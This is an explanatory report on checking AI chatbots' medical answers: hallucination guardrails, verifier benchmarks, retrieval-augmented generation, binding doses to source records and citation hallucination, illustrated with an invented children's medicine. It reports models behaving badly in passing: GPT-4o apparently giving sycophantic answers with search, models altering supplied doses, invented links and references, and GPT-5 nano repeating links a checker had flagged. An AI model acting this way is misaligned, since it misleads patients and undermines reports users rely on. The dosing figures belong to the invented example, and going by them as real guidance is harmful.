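Several companies offer similar checks, free or for sale, but not all of them split the answer into claims. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is software that runs alongside a chatbot and can block its replies. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, it puts the retrieved passages and the whole reply into a template and asks a language model to say yes or no to whether the passages entail the reply. The software converts the answer to a score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot declines to respond if the score is below 0.5. The operator has to turn the check on for the types of question that need it. A separate check, for cases without documents, compares the reply with two more answers from the same model. It tests whether the model is consistent, not whether evidence supports the reply.

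The result depends heavily on which model answers the question. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a November 2023 test with 100 correct answers and 100 artificial wrong ones. One version of GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the correct answers and 69% of the wrong ones, while another recognised 76% and 89%. These models are long out of date, but newer ones can differ in the same way, as models A and C do.

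OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a guardrail in which a model finds the factual claims in a reply, searches the operator's documents for each, and flags any that the documents contradict or fail to support. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7. OpenAI tested the guardrail on 300 statements about three companies, with 15 financial filings as evidence. Half of the statements were unsupported or contradicted. At the setting where the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 80% of the unsupported or contradicted statements, 80.6% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the supported ones.

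Checks with the default model took a median of 7 seconds, but one in 20 took longer than 43 seconds. With GPT-5, the median was 34 seconds, and one in 20 took about nine minutes or longer.

The two products respond in opposite ways when the verifier gives no usable verdict. If OpenAI's verifier returns something the software cannot read, the guardrail reports an error but does not flag the reply. If NVIDIA's verifier runs out of space before it gives a verdict, the software assigns a score of 0 and blocks the reply. An operator who answers questions about doses should prefer NVIDIA's approach, even though it will sometimes block a correct reply.

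Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, offers two checks. One is the grounding check, which needs a reference source and the user's question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. It gives one score for whether the source supports the reply and another for whether the reply is relevant, and the customer sets a threshold for each. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) calls this protection for "truthfulness", but the scores measure only groundedness and relevance.

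AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* introduces the other check, which uses formal logic. The software translates the operator's written rules and the reply into logical statements, then tests whether the two conflict. For the children's medicine, one rule would be that a single dose in milligrams equals 15 times the child's weight in kilograms. If the reply gave a dose of 1,800 mg for a 12 kg child, the software could prove a conflict, because 15 × 12 = 180. This check suits dosing better than asking a language model whether two texts agree.

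However, the proof covers only the translated statements. If the software translated "per day" as "per dose", it would reason correctly from the wrong rule. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* repeats Amazon's claim that these checks, which are part of its own product, are 99% accurate.

Vendors have also published comparisons that favour their own tools. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* used official documents from the European Medicines Agency and seven language models' answers to 69 questions that health professionals had sent to drug information centres. Six rival tools each judged between 53.6% and 62.3% of the 483 answers correctly, while Blue Guardrails' own tool judged 94.4% correctly. The company notes that flagging every answer would score about 45%. Flagging none would therefore score about 55%, slightly more than the weakest rival's 53.6%.

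Blue Guardrails' test is useful because it uses real questions about medicines, but the company chose the data and the settings. It tuned three of the rival tools for a measure other than the accuracy it reported, and it tested Microsoft's tool on only 294 of the answers because the others came with too much text. MiniCheck was among the tools that did little better than guessing in this test, but Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks it second, with 0.75, behind Guardrails AI's own tool, with 0.77. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a product without an independent test.

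### Whether a verifier's accuracy carries over to new text

MiniCheck's contrasting results could reflect the vendors' methods, but a verifier's accuracy can also vary widely in a neutral test. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 sentences from four datasets, where human annotators had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each sentence. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

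| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was trained on general sentence pairs. Of the eight methods, it did best on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but hardly better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore, which compares word meanings without testing for entailment, did the reverse. None of the eight methods came close to the best score on every dataset.

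The entailment model's score may have collapsed on LFQA because the evidence there is longer, averaging 321 words against 103 in AttributedQA. But the model did no better when the researchers let it read twice as much text. It was the best scorer on HAGRID, another set of long answers, where the evidence consists of short quotations. Ding and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause.

They then picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each dataset as the fourth. The chosen scorer's AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the new dataset. A hospital therefore has little reason to trust a verifier because it did well on news or web searches, and should test it on a hand-labelled sample of the hospital's own documents.

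Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model used as a judge, was more stable. Its score never fell below 0.73, although it cost about 100 times as much and was not the best on every dataset. It also returned usable scores for only 408 of the 480 sentences in its sample. In a separate calculation, Ding and colleagues counted the other 72 as coin flips, and the results stayed above chance, but the missing sentences could have been unusually difficult.

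### Errors that pass the check

Splitting a reply into claims can cause errors by removing a condition. Suppose a reply reads, "Your child can have up to 60 mg/kg, spread over the day." A careless split might produce the claim "The child can have 60 mg/kg", and a verifier that found 60 mg/kg on the label might accept it. Given as a single dose, 60 mg/kg is four times too much. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* advises developers to judge the whole reply as well as each sentence, to avoid losing context. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts was not split, the verifier tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them.

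Long texts with one wrong detail are hard to check for the same reason. In one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, which pairs news articles with multi-sentence summaries, 57 claims were unsupported. Model A caught 21 of them when it checked each summary as a whole. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked the sentences separately, but it still missed 24.

Checking whether the number in a claim also appears in the source is a poor test of whether the claim is true. "One dose for a 12 kg child is 180 mg" is true, but this test would reject it because 180 isn't on the label. It would accept the false claim "One dose is 60 mg/kg" because 60 appears there as the daily limit. Hobbs and Hinson included a rule that compares numbers, and it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were much more common in the benchmark, so the rule changed the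 verdict on a little under 0.5% of claims in each group, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A useful check on doses has to compare the quantity, unit, period and patient together, and multiply the dose per kilogram by the patient's weight.

Checking individual claims cannot reveal what an answer left out. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers "One dose is 15 mg/kg" but never mentions the daily limit. The answer scores 100% because its only claim is supported, but a parent might give six doses in a day, a total of 90 mg/kg, when the limit is 60 mg/kg. F1@K penalizes short answers, but the chatbot could avoid the penalty by adding true statements about the bottle. To detect the omission, someone who knows the medicine has to list what the answer must contain.

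Language models can judge claims less accurately with weak evidence than with none. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested systems that search for evidence and then judge claims. On social-media posts about the climate, language models became less accurate when given passages found by keyword search. The best search method put only about 12% of the relevant documents among its first five results. The most accurate system on these posts, at 62%, was given only the claims. It had probably learned how false claims in the dataset tend to be worded, which would be of little use elsewhere.

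When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with evidence that people had selected, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. Rankings also changed between subjects. The system that did best on biomedical claims, with a score of 0.70, scored 0.31 on the climate posts. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) likewise found large differences between how well models judged ready-made claims and handled the whole fact-checking process.

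A larger collection of documents can make the search harder. In OpenAI's test, the default model's AUROC fell from 0.91 with 1 megabyte of documents to 0.80 with 105 megabytes, though GPT-5's did not decline steadily. Outdated documents are a separate problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that verifiers sometimes accepted outdated evidence without questioning it, so they could accept an outdated dose because an old drug label supports it.

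The verifier may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Ding and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, models from rival companies, to label 160 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the two models scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human annotators. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but the result shows that agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

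Agreement was more informative in Hobbs and Hinson's test. When models A and B, also from different companies, were both highly confident that a document supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. But these cases made up only a fifth of the claims, and were probably the easiest ones.

A judge model is most likely to miss an error it shares with the answering model when it has no document to check. If both models had learned a medicine's old label, the judge would approve an outdated dose, even if the models came from different companies. Giving the judge the new label would help, as long as it relied on the label and not on what it learned in training.

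## Retrieval that ties each stated value to its source

A verifier checks an answer against the label after the model writes the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the label beforehand by fetching documents for a question and giving them to the model to answer from. This should make a chatbot less likely to repeat an old dose from its training data. But in ordinary RAG the model still writes every figure itself, and the search may have fetched the wrong text. Source binding is stricter because it keeps each critical value linked to an identified passage or record.

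### From a question to an answer

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. This is how it would work for a question about the invented children's medicine.

1. The operator chooses documents, such as drug labels and clinical guidelines. Software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
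2. A parent asks how much to give a 12 kg child, and the software converts the question into a vector too.
3. The software scores the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's, and keeps the k highest.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, along with the question.
5. The model writes the answer.

The usual score is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is

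cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|).

With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more but are scored the same way. The score measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This is a weakness for dosing, because two leaflets for the same medicine in different strengths might differ in only a few figures, and a search could easily rank the wrong one first.

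In step 5, the model can produce a number that no passage contains. Its next-word probabilities depend on its training as well as on the passages. A passage with "15 mg per kilogram" makes "15" much more likely, but "150" still has some probability, and the software doesn't rule it out. Banning figures that aren't in the passages would also block the correct 180 mg.

A model can override a figure it has been given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Such a correction might protect a patient if the label had a misprint, but it could also bring back an old dose that the manufacturer had just changed.

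Steps 3 and 4 can also go wrong, and Kim and colleagues measured how often. They took 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and retrieved 16 passages for each question from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts judged the results. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements a correct answer had to contain.

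Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported just a third of the essential statements. Retrieving fewer passages would have been worse, since the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam questions.

The models also missed relevant passages they had received and cited irrelevant ones. Each question had about 3.5 relevant passages on average, of which GPT-4o cited 1.8, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages, and over a third of Llama's references didn't come from any of the passages.

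### Answers with and without retrieval

Kim and colleagues also had both models answer the same 200 questions without any passages. GPT-4o gave fully factual answers to 68% of the questions without retrieval and 62% with it, a difference of 12 answers. Llama's rate fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of two answers, which could easily be chance. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, but the same person judged all the answers to a given question, which makes the comparison more reliable. The results are good evidence that plain retrieval did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

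Llama's individual statements were right 94% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 86% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97% and 95%. Irrelevant passages may have misled Llama, the smaller model, but questions for which the search finds relevant passages may also be easier to answer.

Adding a filter and a second search improved the results. The filter, trained on the experts' judgements, removes irrelevant passages, and the second search uses the model's first answer as the query. With both, Llama's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 67.2% without retrieval to 76.2%, while plain retrieval with the same number of passages gave 66.0%. On MedMCQA, another question set, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 64.8%, but plain retrieval alone reached 62.0%. These results come from the best of six settings for the number of passages, so an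 operator who had to choose a setting in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on the two hardest sets and nothing on three others, where it already scored at least 86% without retrieval. A strong model already answers most common questions correctly, so retrieval can fix fewer of its answers and a distracting passage can make more of them wrong. *DrugRAG* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 92% of the paper's pharmacy questions correctly with no documents, so retrieval could correct at most 8% of the answers and might introduce errors into some of the rest.

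GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) describes a more recent comparison in *Nature Medicine*, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because it tested whole products, which can differ in much besides how they search.

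A Brazilian trial tested a task closer to dosing. Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, asked 62 doctors, nurses and dentists to write prescriptions for simulated patients. A model then generated instructions for the patient, and the professionals judged them without knowing which model had produced them. Llama-3.1-8B was used with or without the official patient leaflets, and ChatGPT-4.0 was used without them. Each produced instructions for 66 assessments.

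| Assessments that found | Llama | Llama with leaflets | ChatGPT-4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or vague instructions | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Factual errors that were not medical | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Unrelated or meaningless information | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Instructions that could lead to incorrect use | 19 | 19 | 15 |

The leaflets seem to have made the small model's instructions clearer, but they did not reduce the most dangerous kind of error. The larger model did better on two of the four measures without any leaflets. The counts are small and the professionals often disagreed, so only the biggest differences deserve much weight. Still, putting a leaflet in the prompt clearly wasn't enough to prevent instructions that could lead to misuse.

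Retrieval can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 on 83 lists of three to six medicines, asking whether any two interacted and, if so, which. They took the correct answers from Lexicomp, a professional interaction checker. They ran each list five times with the ordinary model and five times with a version that could make one web search.

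On average, 54.7% of answers were correct without search and 69.2% with it. But for the 24 lists with no interaction, the median share of correct answers, out of five per list, fell from 100% without search to 40% with it.

| Lists | All five right without search | All five right with search |
|---|---|---|
| 59 with an interaction | 18 (31%) | 43 (73%) |
| 24 without one | 15 (63%) | 2 (8%) |

The overall gain therefore depends on the share of lists that contain an interaction. Search added 42 percentage points where there was an interaction and subtracted 54 where there was none, so by this measure it helps only if more than about 56% of lists contain one. In the test, 71% did. At a pharmacy whose patients mostly take compatible medicines, search could make the system worse by producing false warnings about safe combinations.

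Henry and colleagues suggest that the model may have been sycophantic, meaning that it tended to give the answer the question seemed to imply. The web may also contain a warning about almost any pair of common drugs, including pairs that Lexicomp does not list, in which case some of the errors would be disagreements between sources. The two versions of GPT-4o are also different models, so search may not explain the whole difference in their results.

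### Four ways to bind a value

A model can ignore or alter what it retrieves, so developers can reduce or remove its role in copying critical values. Each further reduction prevents an error that the previous one allows.

The weakest form of source binding gives every passage an identifier and requires the model to attach one to each value, as in "15 mg per kilogram [passage 2]". Software can reject an identifier that doesn't match any retrieved passage, but it doesn't check the figure, so the model can still write "150 mg per kilogram [passage 2]" when the passage says 15. A reader could follow the link and notice the error, but only if the passage is short enough to read. For that reason, *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) links answers to parts of sentences instead of long passages. Separate tests check whether a citation supports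 its claim.

Verbatim quotation is a stricter method, in which the model returns only a location, such as the third sentence of passage 2, and software copies the text from there to the screen. Since the model never writes the figure, it cannot turn 15 into 150. In a looser version, the model writes the quotation and software searches for the same words in a trusted collection. After training, the models in *Verifiable by Design* (2024) produced up to 130% more of this kind of quotation from sources such as Wikipedia.

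Either way, the quoted words are real but may be the wrong ones, such as the daily limit when the question was about a single dose. Copying whole sentences would reduce this risk because the words "in a day" would be included. Quotation also can't give the parent a dose for a 12 kg child, because no sentence on the label contains one.

A structured record stores each value in its own field, together with its unit and meaning. The model writes a sentence with a gap for the single dose, and software fills the gap from the field of that name. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes a related method in which the model writes the number but software checks it before display. Each entry in the data has the form

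c = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩,

where v* is the reference value, u its unit and m further details such as the dataset's version. The model has to tag each number with the identifier of an entry. The software converts the number to the entry's unit, calls the result v̂, and compares it with v* under a rule that the operator has chosen:

- exact match: v̂ = v*;
- rounded match: v̂ and v* are equal after rounding to d decimal places;
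- scaled match: v̂ × s = v* for a permitted factor s, such as a thousand;
- approximate match: v̂ is within max(δ, ρ|v*|) of v*, and the text includes a word such as "about".

In Solatorio's example, the Philippines' economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, and a reply of "6%" passes if the operator allows rounding to whole numbers. The same rule would let 8 ml pass for 7.5 ml. An approximate match with ρ at 10% would accept anything from "about 162 mg" to "about 198 mg" for a dose of 180 mg. The scaled match is the most dangerous for medicines. Taken literally, it would accept 0.18 mg for 180 mg, because 0.18 × 1,000 = 180 and the formula doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear. Solatorio suggests that data providers could require exact equality for clinical doses.

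The program that displays the answer checks each number and marks those it verifies. The model cannot create this mark by writing a tick or the word "verified" in its text. Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if some entry matches it, and that a number with no tag, a nonexistent identifier or a failed comparison never does. Unmarked numbers can still appear on the screen. A parent might not notice that the mark is missing beside 1,800 mg, so an operator who gives doses should block unverified numbers.

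The proof also doesn't show that the model chose the right entry. "One dose is 60 mg per kilogram" would get the mark if the model tagged the number with the daily limit's identifier. Filling gaps is safer here if the software writes the whole phrase, including the unit and the time period, as in "60 mg per kilogram in a day".

Putting a structured record in the prompt and asking the model to read it gives none of these guarantees. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models on patients' records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, by having them list each patient's current medicines. The models left medicines out more often than they invented them. In the worst case, only 73% of the medicines a model listed matched the record. Some mismatches were harmless. For example, one model added a drug's code number to its name, so an exact text comparison failed. Software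 that inserts or checks values should therefore identify medicines by their codes and keep exact matching for the numbers.

Models tend to fill in fields that the source leaves empty, so a binding system needs a rule for these as well. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other recent models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. Most of the medication details they made up were generic names, which are never printed on the prescriptions. The models had to infer these names and often got them wrong. A binding system should leave the generic name blank until a drug dictionary supplies it.

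The strictest design also moves the arithmetic out of the model. The model's only job is to pick out the child's weight and the medicine, and a calculator applies a fixed formula to the record:

volume = weight × dose per kilogram ÷ concentration = 12 × 15 ÷ 24 = 7.5 ml.

Using a calculator prevents mistakes in multiplication, and the calculator can reject a figure whose unit doesn't fit the formula. Amazon's logic check, by comparison, tests an answer the model has already written. But a calculator doesn't check whether its inputs were recorded correctly. If the parent's scales show 12 pounds and the system records 12 kilograms, the formula still returns 180 mg, although the child weighs about 5.4 kg and should get about 82 mg.

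### What a dosing record has to contain

The formula uses three numbers, but if a record held only a dose and a concentration, the software could not check whether they apply to this child. The following fields, which include details invented to complete the example, would make that check possible.

| Field | Example | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Children, dosed by weight | An adult's fixed dose goes to a child |
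| Route | By mouth | The dose for an injection goes to a liquid |
| Single dose and daily limit | 15 and 60 mg per kilogram | One stands in for the other |
| Form and strength | Suspension, 120 mg in 5 ml | The right milligrams become the wrong volume |
| Version | Third revision of the label | Nobody can tell which text the dose came from |
| Date | In force since 1 March 2026 | A withdrawn dose looks current |

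The software needs the date to choose the label in force today. If a child is harmed, an investigator needs the version to see which text the system relied on, because the label may have changed since the system answered.

These facts often come from different parts of a label. *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of questions about US drug labels, sorts its questions into nine topics, with separate topics for dosage, forms and strengths, and specific populations. A question about what volume of a medicine to give a child draws on all three. If the search returns only the passage about dosage, the model has the dose of 15 mg per kilogram but not the concentration, and may fill that in from memory.

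A language model's memory is an unreliable source for drug strengths. When Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every form and strength of 290 medicines sold in the United States, it got the whole list right for only 138. It also mixed up details from different forms of the same drug. When asked to write an order for the antidepressant bupropion, it chose the immediate-release form with a 150 mg tablet twice a day. That tablet and schedule belong to the sustained-release form, and the immediate-release form doesn't come as a 150 mg tablet. A system that checked one value at a time could still find a source for each detail, so a binding system should require every value in a dose to come from the same record.

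### The right milligrams in the wrong volume

Suppose the manufacturer also sells the children's medicine as a stronger suspension, with 250 mg in 5 ml, or 50 mg per millilitre. The parent of the 12 kg child has bought this one. The system fetches the correct leaflet, but the model still answers "Give 7.5 ml", the volume for the weaker product. The child gets

7.5 × 50 = 375 mg,

where the right dose is 180 mg. Two such doses come to 750 mg, more than the 720 mg allowed in a whole day. The correct volume is 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 ml.

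An identifier would not prevent this error, because "7.5 ml [passage 1]" could link to the correct leaflet. Quotation would show the correct strength, "250 mg in 5 ml", but the wrong volume could still appear beside it. A structured record would supply the right strength and dose per kilogram, but no record has a field for this child's volume, so the model might still write 7.5 from memory. A calculator that takes both values from the record for the stronger suspension returns 3.6 ml. Software could also catch the error by calculating the dose from the stated volume: 7.5 ml × 50 mg/ml ÷ 12 kg = 31.25 mg/kg, which does not match the 15 mg/kg in the record.

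Now suppose the parent has the weaker suspension and the system fetches the record for the stronger one. Every value comes from a single, current record, and the calculator correctly returns 3.6 ml. But 3.6 ml of the weaker suspension contains only 3.6 × 24 = 86.4 mg, less than half the dose, and the careless answer of 7.5 ml would have been right. Binding can't detect this error, because the system chose the wrong record. The system has to ask the parent to read the strength off the bottle, and abstain if the parent can't.

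### When the record is the wrong one

Once software copies and calculates the values, the main source of error is choosing the wrong record. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app that reads handwritten prescriptions in rural Bangladesh and looks up each medicine in a dictionary. The app matched a syrup called Napa to a morphine product. The lookup then worked correctly and gave three warnings about interactions with morphine, which the patient was not taking.

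Such errors occurred in only two of 89 lines in the test because the app sent doubtful names to a person. But the researcher testing the app confirmed a wrong match when it suggested dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, for a line that said ketorolac, a painkiller. Although people rejected 18 of the app's 28 suggestions, a plausible suggestion may make a wrong match harder to notice. About a quarter of the written names were not in the dictionary, and the app left those for someone to check by hand.

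Missing documents can lead a RAG system to a wrong answer that is harder to notice. If the index has no leaflet for a medicine, cosine similarity still ranks something first, perhaps the leaflet for a related drug. An exact lookup by product code would return nothing, which is much more useful. Similarly, a search may rank an adult dosing table highly for a question about a child, while a filter on the population field would exclude it.

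Outdated text is harder to screen out by search, because an old label and its replacement can be almost identical. If the children's dose was once 20 mg per kilogram and is now 15, a search that returned both labels would give the model both doses, and it could quote either accurately. Filtering by date removes the old label if someone has recorded when it stopped applying. Dates don't help when a current hospital guideline and a current label give different doses. The operator then has to decide in advance which source takes priority, or have the system show both to a pharmacist. Merging sources can create a record that matches no product on sale. When a brand had several formulations, the smartphone app combined all their ingredients, so it could warn about an ingredient that the patient's version did not contain.

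Patients' records can also conflict with what patients take. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) lists failures of a system that reviewed prescriptions in the UK. A drug dictionary could prevent some of them. For example, the system treated Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, as containing clopidogrel in one case and as an opioid in another. But one patient's record listed simvastatin even though a note showed that the patient had been told to stop it during a course of antibiotics. Another patient had type 1 diabetes and must have been taking insulin to stay alive, but the primary care record didn't list it because specialist services supplied it. A system that copied these records exactly would still have been wrong about what both patients were taking.

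## Requiring citations and testing whether they hold

A chatbot that answers from the open web has no structured record to copy figures from, so the model usually writes the answer itself and attaches links. A developer can require a link for every claim. A link gives readers somewhere to check, but the source may not exist, may not support the claim, may not have been used to write it, or may be a poor source for the question.

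### One dose and four possible faults

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of the invented children's medicine to give a 12 kg child in a single dose. The chatbot correctly answers "180 mg" and adds a link.

The link might lead nowhere because the model made up the address. Or it might lead to the manufacturer's real label for its adult tablets, which states only an adult dose. That label does not support the claim, even though the claim is true.

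A link to the children's label would pass both tests, since 15 × 12 = 180. But the model may have written 180 from its training and then attached the label because it matched. This makes no difference to the parent today, but if the manufacturer later lowers the dose to 12 mg per kilogram, a model that answers from memory will still write 180 mg, now with a link to a label that implies 144 mg.

A parenting blog is a poor source for a child's medicine dose, even if it copied the right dose from the label, because nobody has to correct the blog when the label changes. A citation to it can still point to a real page that supports the claim, and that page may be where the model found the figure.

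*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. It argues that the usual display of citations often settles only whether the source exists, and not always reliably. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

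### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well the citations in an answer support its claims:

citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Here is an answer with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Cited source | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The suspension contains 120 mg in 5 ml | Children's label | Yes |
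| One dose is 15 mg per kilogram | Children's label | Yes |
| The same claim | Adult label | No |
| The daily limit is 60 mg per kilogram | Children's label | Yes |
| One dose for a 12 kg child is 7.5 ml | Adult label | No |

Citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 3/4 = 75%. Three of the five citations support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 3/5 = 60%. All four claims are true, including the one about 7.5 ml, whose only citation does not support it.

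A developer can raise either measure without improving the answer. Deleting both links to the adult label would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 75%. Attaching both labels to every claim would raise recall to 100%, since the children's label implies the 7.5 ml, but precision would fall to 4/8 = 50%. A vendor that reports only one figure therefore omits information readers need to judge the citations.

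In an early audit of four search engines that write answers, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote these figures in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*

### Links and references that do not exist

The easiest property to test is whether a cited page exists, because software can request it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the pages cited by ten systems that had answered research questions about finance, science and technology. When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning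 that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none. These are the results for five of the ten systems.

| System | Links that failed | Links classed as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

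None of the dead links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written addresses that did not come from search results, but the researchers could not inspect the systems to check. They call the hallucination rates in their study lower bounds. However, the archive is incomplete, and any real page it never saved would count as hallucinated, which would push the rates up.

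Deep research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports, had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for ordinary models with search. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that agent rather than agents in general. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for ordinary models.

The researchers also tested three newer models on expert-written questions from 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures include stale links as well as hallucinated ones.

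Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that a model can call to test its links before it finishes an answer. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. In a separate tally, they classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as likely hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%, but both figures are far below 16.0%.

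The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site required payment or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or just blocked. The program also works only if the model acts on its warnings. The small GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. An operator could avoid this by having software delete failed links automatically. But no version of this check would catch the adult label, because that page loads normally.

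Language models also make mistakes in references to journal articles. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. Even a small typing error counted as a failure, so not all of the rest were invented. The paper calls its figure an upper bound on reliability because it did not test whether the articles supported the claims they were cited for.

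In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific reference for 70% of the questions. But *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links, only some real ones that had stopped working. How often references are invented therefore depends heavily on the system and the task, and perhaps on how much good material about the subject is online.

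Reference lists can also be incomplete. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts rated the 250 answers. According to HealthDay (2026), the study, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, classed 49.6% of them as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* reports that no chatbot gave a complete and accurate reference list for any prompt. The median completeness score for references was 40%, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

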